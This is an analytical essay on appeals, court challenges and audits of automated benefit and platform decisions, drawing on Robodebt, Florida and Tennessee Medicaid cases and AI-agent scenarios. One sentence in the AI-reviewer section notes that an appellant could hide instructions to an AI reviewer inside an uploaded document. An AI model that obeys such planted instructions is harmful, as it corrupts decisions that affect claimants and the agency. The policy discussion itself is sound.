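Personal Independence Payment, a British benefit for people with disabilities and long-term health conditions, shows how large the gap can be. According to the UK government's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026), claimants won 67% of the appeals about this benefit that tribunals decided at a hearing between April and June 2026. Yet *Personal Independence Payment official statistics to April 2026* reports that tribunal hearings overturned only 3% of all initial decisions.

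The true error rate could be well above 3%, because that figure leaves out the people who gave up, and the department itself changed 19% of appealed decisions before a tribunal heard them.

Also, no one can estimate the overall error rate from the reversal rate without knowing who appeals. In the example, people with a wrong decision are ten times as likely to appeal as everyone else. If they were only about three times as likely, the same 29% reversal rate would mean that one decision in ten was wrong.

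Online platforms have the most appeals. By early 2026, users had contested about 165 million moderation decisions under the EU's Digital Services Act, and the platforms had reversed about 30% of them, according to the European Commission. Outside dispute bodies overturned the platforms' decisions in roughly half of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. The Commission's figures are the largest published on appeals inside companies, but they combine deleted posts with closed accounts, so they give little indication of whether a photographer could recover the account she sells prints from.

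In Australia, the share of decisions changed on review varies widely by subject. In July 2026, the Administrative Review Tribunal's *ART Caseload Report* (2026) put it at 76% for graduate and training visas, 24% for welfare payments and 4% for protection claims from China. The differences may reflect bad decisions, generous settlements or people appealing weak claims because they have nothing to lose, and the rates alone cannot show which.

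### Queues in 2026

The tribunal had 133,745 cases on hand at the end of that month. The Administrative Review Tribunal's *ART Caseload 2025-26* (2025) shows 111,755 a year earlier. At July's pace, members would need about 18 months to finish the cases on hand. The Administrative Review Tribunal's *ART Corporate Plan 2025-26* (2025) attributes the backlog to unprecedented numbers of applications and also cites limited resources and ageing computer systems.

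Visa and protection cases make up 88% of the queue. The median welfare case takes 10 weeks, compared with 63 weeks for the tribunal as a whole. The internal review that comes first has a target of 49 days. Even if both reviews ran to schedule, a recipient whose payment an agent wrongly cut could live on 50 dollars a fortnight for about 17 weeks.

British welfare appeals look more like the example. Between April and June 2026, tribunals received 46,000 new appeals, 55% more than a year earlier, but finished only 9% more cases. The number waiting reached 129,000, and the average finished case had taken 37 weeks.

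Tribunals can shorten a queue by spending less on each case. Carney (2020), who has heard welfare appeals, writes in *Automation in Social Security* that Australia's tribunal had almost stopped using panels of several members, had shortened its hearings and was delivering more decisions orally. Neilson (2026), in *Law Council of Australia notes equity issues in ART reform bill*, reports that the Law Council responded to a bill to reform the present tribunal by insisting that fairness and access to justice matter as much as efficiency. Shorter hearings save money, but they probably also lower the share of cases that reviewers get right, which the example sets at nine in ten.

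### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 until late 2019, tested both kinds of review. Centrelink had long compared the earnings that recipients reported with tax office records, but its officers had not investigated 93% of the apparent mismatches because investigating them cost more than it was worth. The new system raised debts from these mismatches by computer, without human investigation, and left recipients to deal with an online service. It raised 20,000 debts a week, whereas officials had raised about 20,000 a year by hand.

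Its central mistake was to average income. Take a woman on the invented benefit of 800 dollars a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above 300. She has no job for the first half of the year and correctly receives 800 in each of 13 fortnights. She then finds work at 2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. Tax records show only that she earned 26,000 over the year, which averages 1,000 a fortnight. On that income she would have been entitled to 450, so the computer calculates an overpayment of 350 in each of the 13 fortnights and bills her 4,550 dollars, though she owes nothing.

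Carney's 2026 article on welfare review after Robodebt lists the scheme's legal faults. The scheme used averages in place of actual fortnightly income, required recipients to disprove debts instead of requiring the agency to prove them, and raised debts without proper evidence. According to Carney, it raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. The government had to repay or write off $1.75 billion, and a later settlement took the cost to about $2.4 billion.

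#### What merits review did

Merits reviewers correctly rejected the debts in about 210 rulings at the first level of the tribunal that existed at the time. But only one debt in 2,000, or roughly 400 debts, reached the tribunal. At that rate, 15 of the 30,000 people with wrong decisions in the example would reach it, instead of 3,000.

Carney gives several reasons why so few people appealed. The agency expected them to ask the original decision-maker and then an authorised review officer to reconsider before they went to the tribunal. The department often delayed or refused to make the final decision they needed for outside review. Researchers call the effort of dealing with the state "administrative burden", and it is greatest for people with the least money, confidence and knowledge of the system. Some recipients had no reliable internet connection or could not find payslips from years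 before. Carney adds that people living close to poverty may feel an accusation of debt more deeply than others, which could lead them either to fight it or to pay without objecting.

Nobody knows how many people lost at internal review and did not appeal further. The department had not marked Robodebt cases in its files, so staff who later counted the tribunal cases had to search by hand for debts based on suspiciously steady earnings. Repeating this search for internal reviews was not feasible.

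The government then made sure the rulings helped only the people who had won them. First-level hearings were private and the tribunal did not publish its reasons. If the government had appealed, the second level would have heard the case in public, and a ruling there would have called the whole scheme into question. The government appealed none of the 210 rulings, and the royal commission found that this was deliberate.

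The reversal rate is misleading here too, but in the opposite direction. If the tribunal overturned about 210 of roughly 400 debts, an observer might have concluded that about half of Robodebt's debts were sound.

#### What process review did

A court case on a point of law ended the scheme. On 27 November 2019, in *Amato v Commonwealth*, Justice Davies of the Federal Court declared a debt based on averaged income unlawful. Averages were not proper evidence that anybody had been overpaid, so the decision to raise the debt was legally irrational. That reasoning applied to every debt the agency had calculated the same way, whether or not the person had complained.

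One process review case therefore did what 210 merits decisions had not, but only after more than three years. In 1977, the High Court ruled on a policy that denied unemployment payments to school leavers over the summer, and that challenge took only months. Robodebt's secrecy partly explains the difference. Even the experienced lawyers who brought two court challenges to Robodebt did not know exactly how the system worked.

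### A lawful scheme that gets people wrong

Carney asks what would have happened if Robodebt had been faulty but lawful, or if a sophisticated AI system had raised the debts instead of a crude formula. He doubts that, under the rules of the time, either scheme would have ended without a change of government.

This would be convincing if Parliament had authorised averaging. The tribunal would then have had to apply it, just as it must apply the binding formula for disability budgets, and a court would have had no error of law to correct. Even if the woman with the 4,550-dollar bill had proved that she earned nothing in those 13 fortnights, she would still have owed the money.

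The choice between merits review and process review is less clear when a scheme has a sound legal basis but often gets the facts wrong. Merits review can correct each mistake, but only for people who apply, and at Robodebt's rate of appeal hardly anyone would. A court could intervene if the agency had no evidence for a debt, but an agency that uses an AI agent to read payslips will usually have some. If the AI agent misreads one document in 30, its errors will differ from file to file, so a single ruling, such as one on averaging, would not resolve them.

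In the UK, a fault in Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, persisted after adverse findings. The system penalises some people whose payday does not line up with the period in which they earned the money, and the government argued successfully that rebuilding it would cost too much.

### The repairs since

Australia has closed the particular gaps that the government used. The tribunal can now publish anonymised versions of its important welfare rulings. Its President must also tell ministers, agencies and the Administrative Review Council, a revived advisory body, about systemic problems in its cases. If the President refers a problem to an agency, the agency has three months to report to the Council on what it has done.

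Welfare hearings are no longer public at either level, so the effect of these powers depends on the tribunal using them. The tribunal finished 4,358 social security cases in the nine months to June 2025, and by the end of July it had published 104 social security decisions.

Two later scandals show how far the reforms reach. In the first, the welfare agency's computers wrongly divided people's pay between benefit fortnights, producing at least 100,000 incorrect payments. A tribunal panel ruled on the problem in 2024, the department soon suspended recovery of the debts, and the President referred the problem to the Council as its first systemic issue, but the Council declined to hold an inquiry. The dispute about the correct method went to the High Court, and Parliament dealt with the past errors through retrospective legislation and a compensation scheme.

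The other scandal concerned jobseekers. From April 2022, the law allowed officials to cancel a payment when someone missed a requirement, but no longer obliged them to. The computer system kept cancelling payments as if cancellation were still compulsory. The tribunal did not notice this or refer it to anyone. The department recognised the problem itself, and took ten months to pause the penalties.

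The pay-splitting errors also show why large groups of mistakes can stay hidden. They were often small in any one fortnight, so a sensible person might decide an appeal was not worth the trouble. Carney considers the reforms necessary but far from sufficient, and wants a regulator that looks for faults without waiting for complaints.

### AI-written appeals

People who would once have given up can now photograph a letter, ask an AI system what is wrong with it and send a competent appeal the same evening. If this had been possible in 2017 and 60% of Robodebt's 526,000 targets had appealed, reviewing their cases would have taken nearly 800 staff-years. The government could hardly have treated that many appeals as isolated complaints.

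Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. In England, the judge in charge of the Administrative Court suspects that people without lawyers are using AI to file judicial review claims. Guy and Tomlinson (2026), in *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review*, count 2,630 applications in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the year's total would be 44% above the 3,647 applications in 2025. If AI is causing this increase, the effect is striking, because going to court costs money and complaining to an agency is usually free.

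The evidence that AI caused these increases is weaker. New single claims in British employment tribunals rose by 39% in 2025/26, according to the previous edition of the *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly*. Judges warn that AI is increasing the number and complexity of submissions, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*, but they call the evidence anecdotal, according to EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026). Complaints to Britain's Property Ombudsman in the first half of 2026 were more than 50% above their level two years earlier. Loc (2026), in *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes*, lists AI as one cause alongside new housing law and greater awareness of rights. Australia's Federal Court assigned 861 proceedings involving people without lawyers to judges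 in 2025–26, up from 477, but its figures do not link the rise to AI, according to EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026).

Guy and Tomlinson reason that AI-written claims may be weaker on average, because no lawyer has filtered out the bad arguments. Success rates offer a rough test of this. In the example, cheap appeals lower the success rate from 29% to 23%. British welfare claimants, however, won 60% of their hearings in spring 2026, the same as a year earlier. It may be too soon to see a change, since finished cases were 37 weeks old on average.

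AI may also discourage weak complaints. Rose (2026), in *LeO*, describes research by England's Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers. The research found that AI was more likely to persuade unhappy clients not to complain than to complain. Suppose AI raises appeals against wrong decisions to 60% but correctly tells almost everyone else that they have no case, so that only 1% of them appeal, as before. The agency then gets 27,700 appeals instead of 115,000 and needs 69 staff-years instead of 288. It still corrects 16,200 mistakes and wrongly overturns only 970 decisions.

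An agency can influence which of these outcomes occurs. An AI system can give sound advice about an appeal only if it can see the figures and the rule, so a notice that says only "your income went up" gives everyone a reason to appeal. If the notice lists each amount and its source, most people, or their AI systems, can confirm that the decision is right.

Tribunals have mostly responded with rules for the people who appear before them. *Administrative Review Tribunal adopts practice direction on generative AI use in proceedings* (Carolino, 2026) reports that Australian lawyers who breach their professional duties may face regulatory action. Such rules may reduce false citations, but they will not shorten the queue. A tribunal that banned AI help would mainly harm people who cannot afford a lawyer.

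### When reviewers see the AI's answer first

Merits review depends on a fresh look, which is hard when the reviewer's screen already shows an income of 1,800. Reviewers may be as prone to automation bias as the officials whose decisions they check.

Medical researchers have tested how AI suggestions affect human judgment more directly than lawyers have. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans after seeing a grade that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of these grades wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggested grade was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to about 45%.

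If the benefits reviewers in the example were as easily misled as the least experienced radiologists, they would correct about 600 of the 3,000 wrong decisions that people appeal, instead of 2,700. Payslips are easier to read than breast scans, so the real effect would probably be smaller. The Dutch experiments on teachers' contracts found no special deference to algorithms, but they did not test what people would have decided unaided.

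Reviewers can become more independent of an AI system if they record their own finding before seeing the system's. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to record their finding first were less likely to agree with the system, and they were no slower. But they agreed less often whether the system was right or wrong, so the method does not necessarily make reviewers more accurate.

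A merits reviewer is there to provide an independent judgment. In a payment case, the reviewer could open the payslips and pay records first, enter the income herself, and only then see the agent's figure. If the two figures differ, she knows where to look. This is practical when she has four hours for each case, but with 26 minutes she would probably start from the agent's summary and look for reasons to disagree with it.

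### AI as the reviewer

No tribunal discussed here lets AI decide appeals, though that is the obvious way to handle 115,000 of them. According to AI Tracker's *Administrative Review Tribunal*, the Australian tribunal disclosed in June 2026 that its staff were trying out premium features of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and it banned public AI tools.

AI reviewers could add thoroughness as well as capacity. In his 2020 article, Carney described welfare files that often run to several hundred pages, and sometimes to a thousand, full of codes and unformatted data. Members of the tribunal's predecessor could search Centrelink's own computer, and they found mistakes that nobody had suspected, such as income recorded under the wrong payment. Members have since lost this access and receive only the papers that the agency considers relevant. An AI reviewer with access to the full record could read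 all of it in every case. It could also calculate the new payment. Human members almost always send this calculation back to Centrelink because it is so complicated, so even after a successful appeal, the agency's own system usually calculates the rate.

An agency that used such a reviewer on every decision could introduce more mistakes than it corrected. If it reviewed all million decisions, not only the appeals, with a system that was right nine times in ten, the system would correct 27,000 mistakes and wrongly change 97,000 good decisions. To improve on the original decisions, the system would have to be right more than 97% of the time. Current AI systems may well be that accurate on payslips, but the agency should check first.

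The reviewer must also avoid repeating the first agent's mistakes. A reviewer that repeated half of them could correct at most 9,000 of the 18,000 wrong decisions that people appeal, however accurate it was otherwise. Using a different supplier's model would help, as would having the reviewer work from the employer's pay records instead of the first agent's notes.

Other objections concern trust. An agency that chooses and instructs its own AI reviewer could bias it against granting appeals. Outsiders would find this harder to detect than an official's bias, which colleagues might notice. An appellant could hide instructions to the AI in an uploaded document. A person who has lost most of her income may also reasonably want a human to be accountable for the refusal.

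A mixed system meets some of these objections. Suppose an AI reviewer that is right 97 times in 100 checks all 115,000 appeals first. It can grant an appeal alone, but only a person can finally refuse one. It grants about 20,400 and passes about 94,600 to human reviewers, who still need 237 staff-years because most of the original decisions were correct. If human reviewers take only the cases of appellants who ask again, and one in ten does, they need 24 staff-years.

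That saving depends on nine in ten people giving up after a refusal, and the silence under Robodebt had the same source. Those who gave up would include some of the 540 people whose decisions were wrong. The design is defensible only if asking again takes almost no effort, for example replying "yes" to the refusal, and if the first review takes minutes, not weeks. If the agency has already stopped someone's income, it could also send a refusal to a human reviewer automatically, and require a reply only in smaller disputes.

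## Process review at high volume

A court ruling can correct thousands of decisions, while an appeal corrects only one, whether a person or an AI system hears it. The judge's reason for finding one decision unlawful may apply to every decision the agency made the same way.

Suppose that, of the 30,000 decisions the agency gets wrong out of a million each year, 24,000 (80%) have one cause: a large payroll company prints two copies of each payslip on a page, and the agent counts both. The other 6,000 are one-off errors, such as a smudged figure or a letter on the wrong file. One recipient goes to court, and the judge rules that a duplicate payslip is not evidence of a second wage. Applying the ruling to everyone would not fix the one-off errors, but it would correct 24,000 decisions, compared with the 2,700 that merits review corrected when appealing took effort.

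A court order usually covers only the people in the case, so the total depends on what the agency does next.

| What the agency does after losing | Decisions corrected |
|---|---|
| Corrects only the decision about the woman who sued | 1 |
| Writes to everyone affected and corrects the decisions of the one in ten who reply | 2,400 |
| Finds the affected files itself, recalculates and pays | 24,000 |

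The agency can take the last course quickly only if it stored the source of each amount, because it can then search a million files for any document that the agent counted twice. If it stored only the income figures, its staff would have to open every file, which would take more than 100 staff-years at ten minutes each.

### A million letters in Florida

Some shared faults make decisions wrong, as income averaging did under Robodebt. Others only prevent people from finding out whether a decision is wrong, so after a ruling on one of them, most of the work of finding and correcting wrong decisions remains.

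During the pandemic, a federal law kept people enrolled in Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes. When that protection ended in 2023, Florida rechecked who was eligible, and its computers produced hundreds of thousands of termination letters. According to *Case Explainer* (Avery, DeBriere and colleagues, 2026), a summary by lawyers on the winning side, a federal judge ruled on 6 January 2026 that the letters "border on the incomprehensible" and breached the constitutional right to due process. The letters did not give the household size or the income that the state had used. People who phoned to ask often got no answer, because the call centre blocked 54% of calls.

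The case was a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Florida Trib's *Florida said it couldn't fix confusing Medicaid notices* (2026) put the class at nearly 500,000 people, while the State of Florida's *Notice of Compliance* (2026) mentions more than 1 million. The judge barred the state from ending anyone else's family Medicaid over income until it fixed the letters. A federal appeals court upheld the ruling on 4 November (Venkatasubban, *Appeals court upholds ruling that Florida's Medicaid termination notices were unconstitutional*, 2026).

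But the judge had not decided who had lost coverage wrongly, and some class members probably did earn too much to qualify. She declined to restore everyone's coverage and instead ordered the state to send corrected letters and offer each person a hearing, which is a form of merits review. The state sent nearly 1 million letters by 1 May, many of them duplicates. According to the state's *Defendants' First Monthly Status Report* (2026), Florida received 2,270 requests for a hearing in the 90 days allowed. By the end of July it had resolved 1,860 of them, held 42 hearings and restored coverage to 18 people while they waited. The filing does not include the number of people who regained coverage permanently.

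The requests probably came from under 1% of the people who got a letter. Many of the rest may have been ineligible or found other insurance, so the remedy did not necessarily fail. Still, the low number suggests that the table's one-in-ten reply rate may be optimistic. If only 1% replied, the agency would correct 240 of its 24,000 mistakes.

### Sending cases back to the same system

A decision that a judge sends back usually returns to the same staff and software. In the Florida case, a one-year-old lost Medicaid, apparently because officials had not counted everyone in the household. Avery and colleagues recount that after the family sued, the department ended the child's coverage again because of the same mistake. Another family wrongly lost coverage at least four times in a year, even after the state knew that they belonged to the class.

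In the benefits example, if the agency runs the unchanged agent on the 24,000 files, nearly all will come out wrong again, because the payslips still show two copies. If it repairs the fault first, only the one-off errors remain, at 6,000 in a million, so about 144 of the 24,000 decisions will be wrong. The judge can therefore help people far more by ordering the repair before the agency decides again. Courts are often reluctant to order such repairs, because doing so brings them close to running the agency.

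A purely procedural win may not change the system. In 2018 an Arkansas judge barred the state from using an algorithm that set disabled people's hours of home care, because the state had not given the public proper notice before adopting it. The state tried to bring the algorithm back through an emergency rule, and the judge blocked that too. But a state can fix this kind of fault by giving proper notice and adopting the same algorithm, which would give the same people the same hours.

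Tennessee's Medicaid programme, TennCare, started using a new computer system to decide eligibility in March 2019, and the system wrongly ended the coverage of disabled people. The state disputed who was to blame, but the judge held that system and worker errors "are ultimately TennCare's errors and mistakes", according to the National Health Law Program's *AMC Case Explainer* (2024). The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Federal Judge in Tennessee Sides with Individuals Terminated from Medicaid* (2024) counts fifteen issues in the August 2024 ruling, most of which the plaintiffs won. The judge then sent the two sides to mediation to work out a remedy. They had 30 days to choose a mediator and up to four months to shape a plan, according to the National Center for Law and Economic Justice's *Federal court*. The court had found that the state broke the law, but more than five years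 after the system started, the people who lost coverage still did not know what remedy they would get.

The Tennessee judge also could not help people in other states. WPLN's *A court ruling against TennCare drops while Medicaid politics shift* cites an investigation that found similar problems in around 25 states, all using eligibility software from the consulting firm Deloitte. Agencies that buy AI agents from the same supplier may also share faults, and a ruling against one agency would not require the others to check for them.

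### Who gets to court

The Tennessee judge wrote in the *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) that poor and disabled people should not need "luck, perseverance, or zealous lawyering" to get benefits the law gives them. The plaintiffs in Tennessee and Florida needed lawyers from nonprofit organisations. Two of the four mothers who testified in Florida understood what might have gone wrong with their coverage only after they had a lawyer.

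Court cases are also slow. In the Florida Health Justice Project's case, the lawyers filed the complaint in August 2023, the trial took place in the summer of 2024 and the ruling came in January 2026, according to the project's *FHJP Court Victory* (2026). The appeal took another ten months. By the time the lawyers filed, the state had told more than 182,000 people in three months that they were no longer eligible, according to the National Health Law Program's *Chianne D. et al v. Jason Weida, Middle District of Florida*. Lynn Hearn, who directs the Florida Health Justice Project's legal work, told the Florida Trib that class-action rules also forced the lawyers to leave out people in other Medicaid categories who had received equally bad letters.

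Judges can also get the law wrong, and their mistakes affect as many cases as their corrections do. The Dutch tax authority spent years demanding that parents repay a whole year's childcare benefit over small faults, such as failing to prove that they had paid part of the fee. It treated many of them as fraudsters, and an algorithm helped choose which applications its staff checked. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019, so parents who went to court before then faced a line of rulings in the authority's favour. The affair harmed tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

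Maarten Bouwmeester, whom Carney cites, has studied the Dutch affair and the wider risks of automated welfare, and attributes the failure of review partly to secrecy, complicated procedures and a lack of legal aid. Legal aid alone would not have saved the parents while the highest court was against them, but more cases with better lawyers might have changed the judges' minds sooner.

### Good paperwork and bad decisions

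An agency that loses on process learns which documents a judge wants to see. Amy LeBlanc's daughter, who is 11 and has cerebral palsy, lost her Medicaid in 2024 after a letter that never mentioned income. The corrected letter contained what the court required, including the household size and a monthly income of $3,727.75, but did not explain how the state had calculated that income. LeBlanc told the Florida Trib that the state had left out deductions her family could claim because her husband does gig work, so the figure may still have been wrong.

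Suppose a judge quashes the benefits agency's refusal to waive a debt because nobody considered the recipient's hardship. The agency could start considering hardship, or it could add "we have carefully considered your hardship" to every letter. An AI system can write a more convincing letter that discusses her rent and her dying parent, even if neither affected the decision. A judge who reads only the letter would find nothing missing.

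Paperwork also takes time. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that procedural review slows American agencies and leads them to produce "defensive documentation". For example, an agency took three years to change a single number in an air pollution standard, processing 700,000 comments and writing a 200-page preamble. Keller (2022), in *The DSA's Industrial Model for Content Moderation*, raises a similar concern about the EU's rules for online platforms, comparing them to the map in a Borges story that is as large as the territory it shows.

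Long records give challengers more to attack. Suppose each agent run leaves 200 log entries, and one entry in a thousand has a harmless slip, such as a missing time or a wrong version label. About 18% of runs (1 − 0.999^200) would then contain at least one slip, including the runs behind about 176,000 correct decisions. A lawyer would rarely read 200 entries to find a missing time, but an AI system can do it in seconds. If courts quashed decisions for such slips, the agency would have to redo those 176,000 cases and would have a strong reason to log less.

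Judges can refuse to act on a procedural error that made no difference to the outcome, but applying that rule may require them to ask whether the decision was right, which process review normally avoids. A workable rule would ignore harmless errors in a full record and count a missing record against the agency. The same AI tools can be used more usefully to find errors that recur across cases. For example, a legal charity with 300 clients could search all their logs together and find that the agent had counted the same company's payslips twice in 40 of them.

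### Sampling decisions instead of waiting for a case

At the Florida trial, the state played down the wrongful terminations as four cases out of four million. The judge disagreed because evidence about how officials made decisions had convinced her that the risk of error was significant throughout. Checking a random sample of decisions could have settled how often they were wrong, but Hearn told the Florida Trib that the litigation turned up no sign of regular audits that would show this.

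The auditors draw 1,000 of the million decisions by lottery, so that each has the same chance of selection. Reviewers then decide each case again from the original documents. If 30 turn out to be wrong, the estimated error rate is 3%. Another draw might produce 26 or 35, so the estimate needs a margin, and the usual formula is:

1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.011

The margin of error is about 1.1 percentage points either way, which gives a range of 1.9% to 4.1%, or 19,000 to 41,000 wrong decisions a year. Ranges calculated this way include the true rate in about 95 samples out of 100. Sampling 1,000 decisions out of ten million would give almost the same margin. At four hours a case, reviewing the sample takes 2.5 staff-years.

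Unlike appeals, the sample includes people who never complained. It can also reveal causes of errors, since the agent would have counted a payslip twice in about 24 of the 30 wrong decisions.

The reviewers have to be very accurate, though, for the same reason as an AI reviewer that checks every decision. If they are right only nine times in ten, most of the decisions they mark as wrong will be correct, and the audit's error rate will come out at 12.4%. If two reviewers work separately and a decision counts as wrong only when both say so, the rate falls to about 3.4%, as long as they do not tend to make the same mistakes.

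A sample of 1,000 is also likely to miss rare faults. If a fault harms 100 people in a million, the chance that the sample includes any of them is under 10%. Estimates for small groups are imprecise too. If 5% of recipients need an interpreter, the sample will include about 50 of them, and an error rate of 10% in that group would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Auditors who suspect that a system treats a group worse should draw extra cases from that group.

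### Audits and the duty to reopen cases

Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that American courts supervise such systems too sporadically, and that judges who concentrate on individual errors miss systemic faults. Repeated reforms and lawsuits failed to improve the US disability insurance programme, but Haim credits efforts inside the agency with the improvements that did occur. An agency's own staff are well placed to check quality because they know the files and can change the software. However, Haim lists misaligned incentives among the obstacles, and Robodebt shows how serious these can be, since an agency that saves money through a fault has little reason to look for it.

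Outside auditors have less reason to ignore problems. The Florida Auditor General's *Medicaid Eligibility Determinations and Prior Audit Follow-Up* (2026), published in July, examined decisions by the department that lost in court.

Caputo proposes that courts defer to an agency that has tested its AI tools against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. One evaluation could support many decisions, but an agency that changed its model enough to alter the rule it applies would have to go through a new public process. This approach would probably produce better evidence than a million well-written letters. The danger is that a judge might treat good average performance as a sufficient answer to someone who received a bad decision.

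When an audit finds a fault shared by many decisions, it helps the people already harmed only if somebody has to reopen their cases. Between 2013 and 2015, a Michigan state computer system accused unemployed people of fraud, often with no human involvement. While a federal lawsuit was under way, the state rechecked 22,427 of those findings and found that 93% were wrong. People should not have to depend on a lawsuit to have their cases rechecked. A law could give an agency a fixed time, after a court, tribunal or audit finds a shared fault, to list the affected files, correct them, pay what it owes and publish how many there were.

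Such a duty should probably work only in people's favour. Some faults cause overpayments, and if the agency also had to reopen those cases, thousands of recipients would get demands for money they had spent in good faith years earlier.

The law should also say what happens if the agency does nothing. The Florida judge ordered the state to restore full Medicaid to anyone who was due a corrected letter and did not get one by the deadline. Florida's *Defendants' Notice of Compliance* (2026) reports that the state sent every letter in time. For years the state's lawyers had told the judge that fixing the letters would be difficult and costly, so agencies that say they cannot reopen thousands of automated decisions deserve some scepticism.

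### Douek's case for looking at the system

Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, a law review article, goes further and argues that correcting individual errors is the wrong model for overseeing online platforms. Platforms make too many decisions for that model to work, and the important choices come earlier, when engineers and managers design the filters and set the rules. The photographer who lost her account over a beach picture can appeal, but her appeal cannot settle how strict the filter should be. Loosening the filter to delete fewer beach pictures would also leave more pornography online. In an earlier article, *Governing Online Speech*, Douek wrote that the real questions are what error rates are reasonable and which kinds of errors to prefer.

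Douek thinks lawmakers who keep adding notices and appeals create the appearance of accountability. Douek's alternative includes annual moderation plans, compliance reports, quality checks and audits, with a government agency to enforce them.

Klonick (2023), in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, agrees that individual appeals often come too late and offer too little, but objects to choosing between the two approaches. Klonick argues that individual cases are part of the system and that an either-or choice could undo procedural protections that users fought to win. Audits can also become a show. Klonick cites the management scholar Ethan Bernstein, who found that watching factory workers more closely can make them better at hiding what they do. Auditors can reduce that risk by choosing the sample themselves and working from the original documents instead of the agency's checklists.

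Klonick also considers it dangerous to let a government agency oversee speech on private platforms. That objection applies much less to a benefits agency, which the government already runs.

A more basic objection is that statistics do not help the person harmed. If an audit finds that 1% of account closures are wrong, the photographer still has no account, and the auditors cannot tell her whether her closure was one of them. The objection is stronger for benefits, because the law entitles each recipient to the right amount, however accurate the agency is on average. A late remedy is also more useful to a benefits recipient than to many platform users, since 4,500 dollars in arrears will still pay the rent, while a post about an election may be worthless by the time the platform restores it.

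Someone who shares Douek's view could reply that if a sample taking 2.5 staff-years leads the agency to repair the payslip fault, it prevents 24,000 mistakes in the following year, while 32 staff-years of appeals correct 2,700. That is a good reason to put staff on the sample first, but it doesn't justify turning away the woman whose payslip had a smudged figure, because the auditors have a one in a thousand chance of drawing her file.

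## Which review suits which agent action

Whether an error is one-off or shared is one of six questions that help match an agent's action with a kind of review. The woman with the smudged payslip needs somebody to look at her file, while the 24,000 people whose payroll company printed two copies of each payslip need somebody to repair the agent and reopen their cases.

### Six questions

The choice of review depends mostly on whether anyone can undo the action. A benefits agency can pay money it wrongly withheld, but a housing office that has given a flat to the wrong family cannot take it back without evicting them. If the harm is permanent, a review can only decide who pays for it.

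It also matters whether a reviewer could find a right answer. A merits reviewer with the records can work out what a woman earned in a fortnight or when a parcel arrived. But people would not all agree on whether a street needs another bar.

A similar divide separates rules from discretion, and it affects how useful a win in court is. Under a rule, the agency has to reach the result that follows from the facts, so sending the case back mostly adds delay. An official with discretion, however, may honestly decide differently the second time.

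The choice of review also depends on whether many people share the error, whether the operator is a public body or a company, and how much the person stands to lose. Someone in dispute with a company usually cannot seek judicial review, and a small loss does not justify a long review of any kind.

A person's objection is often a good guide to the review she needs. According to Dignum and colleagues, contestation can rest on many kinds of argument. If a bank's system has wrongly recorded her as unemployed, a merits reviewer can accept her employment record as evidence. If she argues that the system chose the wrong rule, either kind of reviewer can consider the point. If she argues that it approved somebody just like her, she needs to see other people's cases, which a reviewer with one file seldom has. If she complains that the result follows the rules but is unfair, perhaps neither reviewer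 can act on it.

### Six actions

| Action | Is there a right answer? | Rule or discretion? | Can anyone undo it? | Likely error | Operator | What the person may lose | Best first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shop's agent refuses a refund | Yes | Rule | Yes | Either kind | Company | Little | Quick merits check |
| A platform's agent closes an account | Usually | Rule, loosely worded | Yes, but not the lost sales | Often shared | Company | Sometimes a livelihood | Merits review, with the account open meanwhile |
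| A benefits agent cuts a payment and raises a debt | Yes | Rule | Yes, with arrears | Either kind | Public body | Rent and food | Merits review, with the old payment continuing |
| An agent sends money or deletes files by mistake | Yes, and nobody disputes it | The owner's instructions | Often not | One-off, through a shared weakness | Usually a company | Possibly a business | A delay before the action, then compensation |
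| An agent recommends refusing a discretionary licence | Not a single one | Discretion | Yes, by granting it later | Either kind | Public body | A planned business | Merits review if the law offers it, otherwise process review |
| An agent ranks a waiting list and tells no one | For the points, yes; for their weights, no | Rule, resting on a policy choice | Not once the places have gone | Shared | Public body | Years of waiting | Notice to everyone, then process review or an audit |

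Suppose a shop promises refunds within 30 days of delivery. A customer returns a 120-dollar coat after 20 days, but the agent refuses the refund because it counted from the day she ordered. Merits review suits this case, because an employee can check the delivery record and settle the claim in five minutes. A process review finding that the shop considered her request carelessly would not help her, because she is owed the refund however carefully the shop considered it. A four-hour review at 40 dollars an hour would cost 160 dollars, more than the coat, so the shop would do better to pay any doubtful claim of this size.

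But a quick reviewer may apply the wrong standard. *Courts to Companies* (PYMNTS, 2026) recounts how Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, to buy a full-fare ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow this, and it refused the claim. An employee who checked the refusal against that policy would have upheld it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal decided the claim on its merits. It rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, held the airline liable for them, and ordered it to pay.

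The photographer whose account a platform closed over a beach picture has more to lose. If she sells 300 dollars' worth of prints a week and her appeal takes three weeks, she loses 900 dollars that she won't get back when the account reopens. The platform could hide the disputed picture and leave the rest of her account open until someone reviews it. That would be a bad rule for accounts that send fraudulent links, since each extra day they stay open harms other people. Abiri would have the review follow a published timeline and give reviewers access to what they need.

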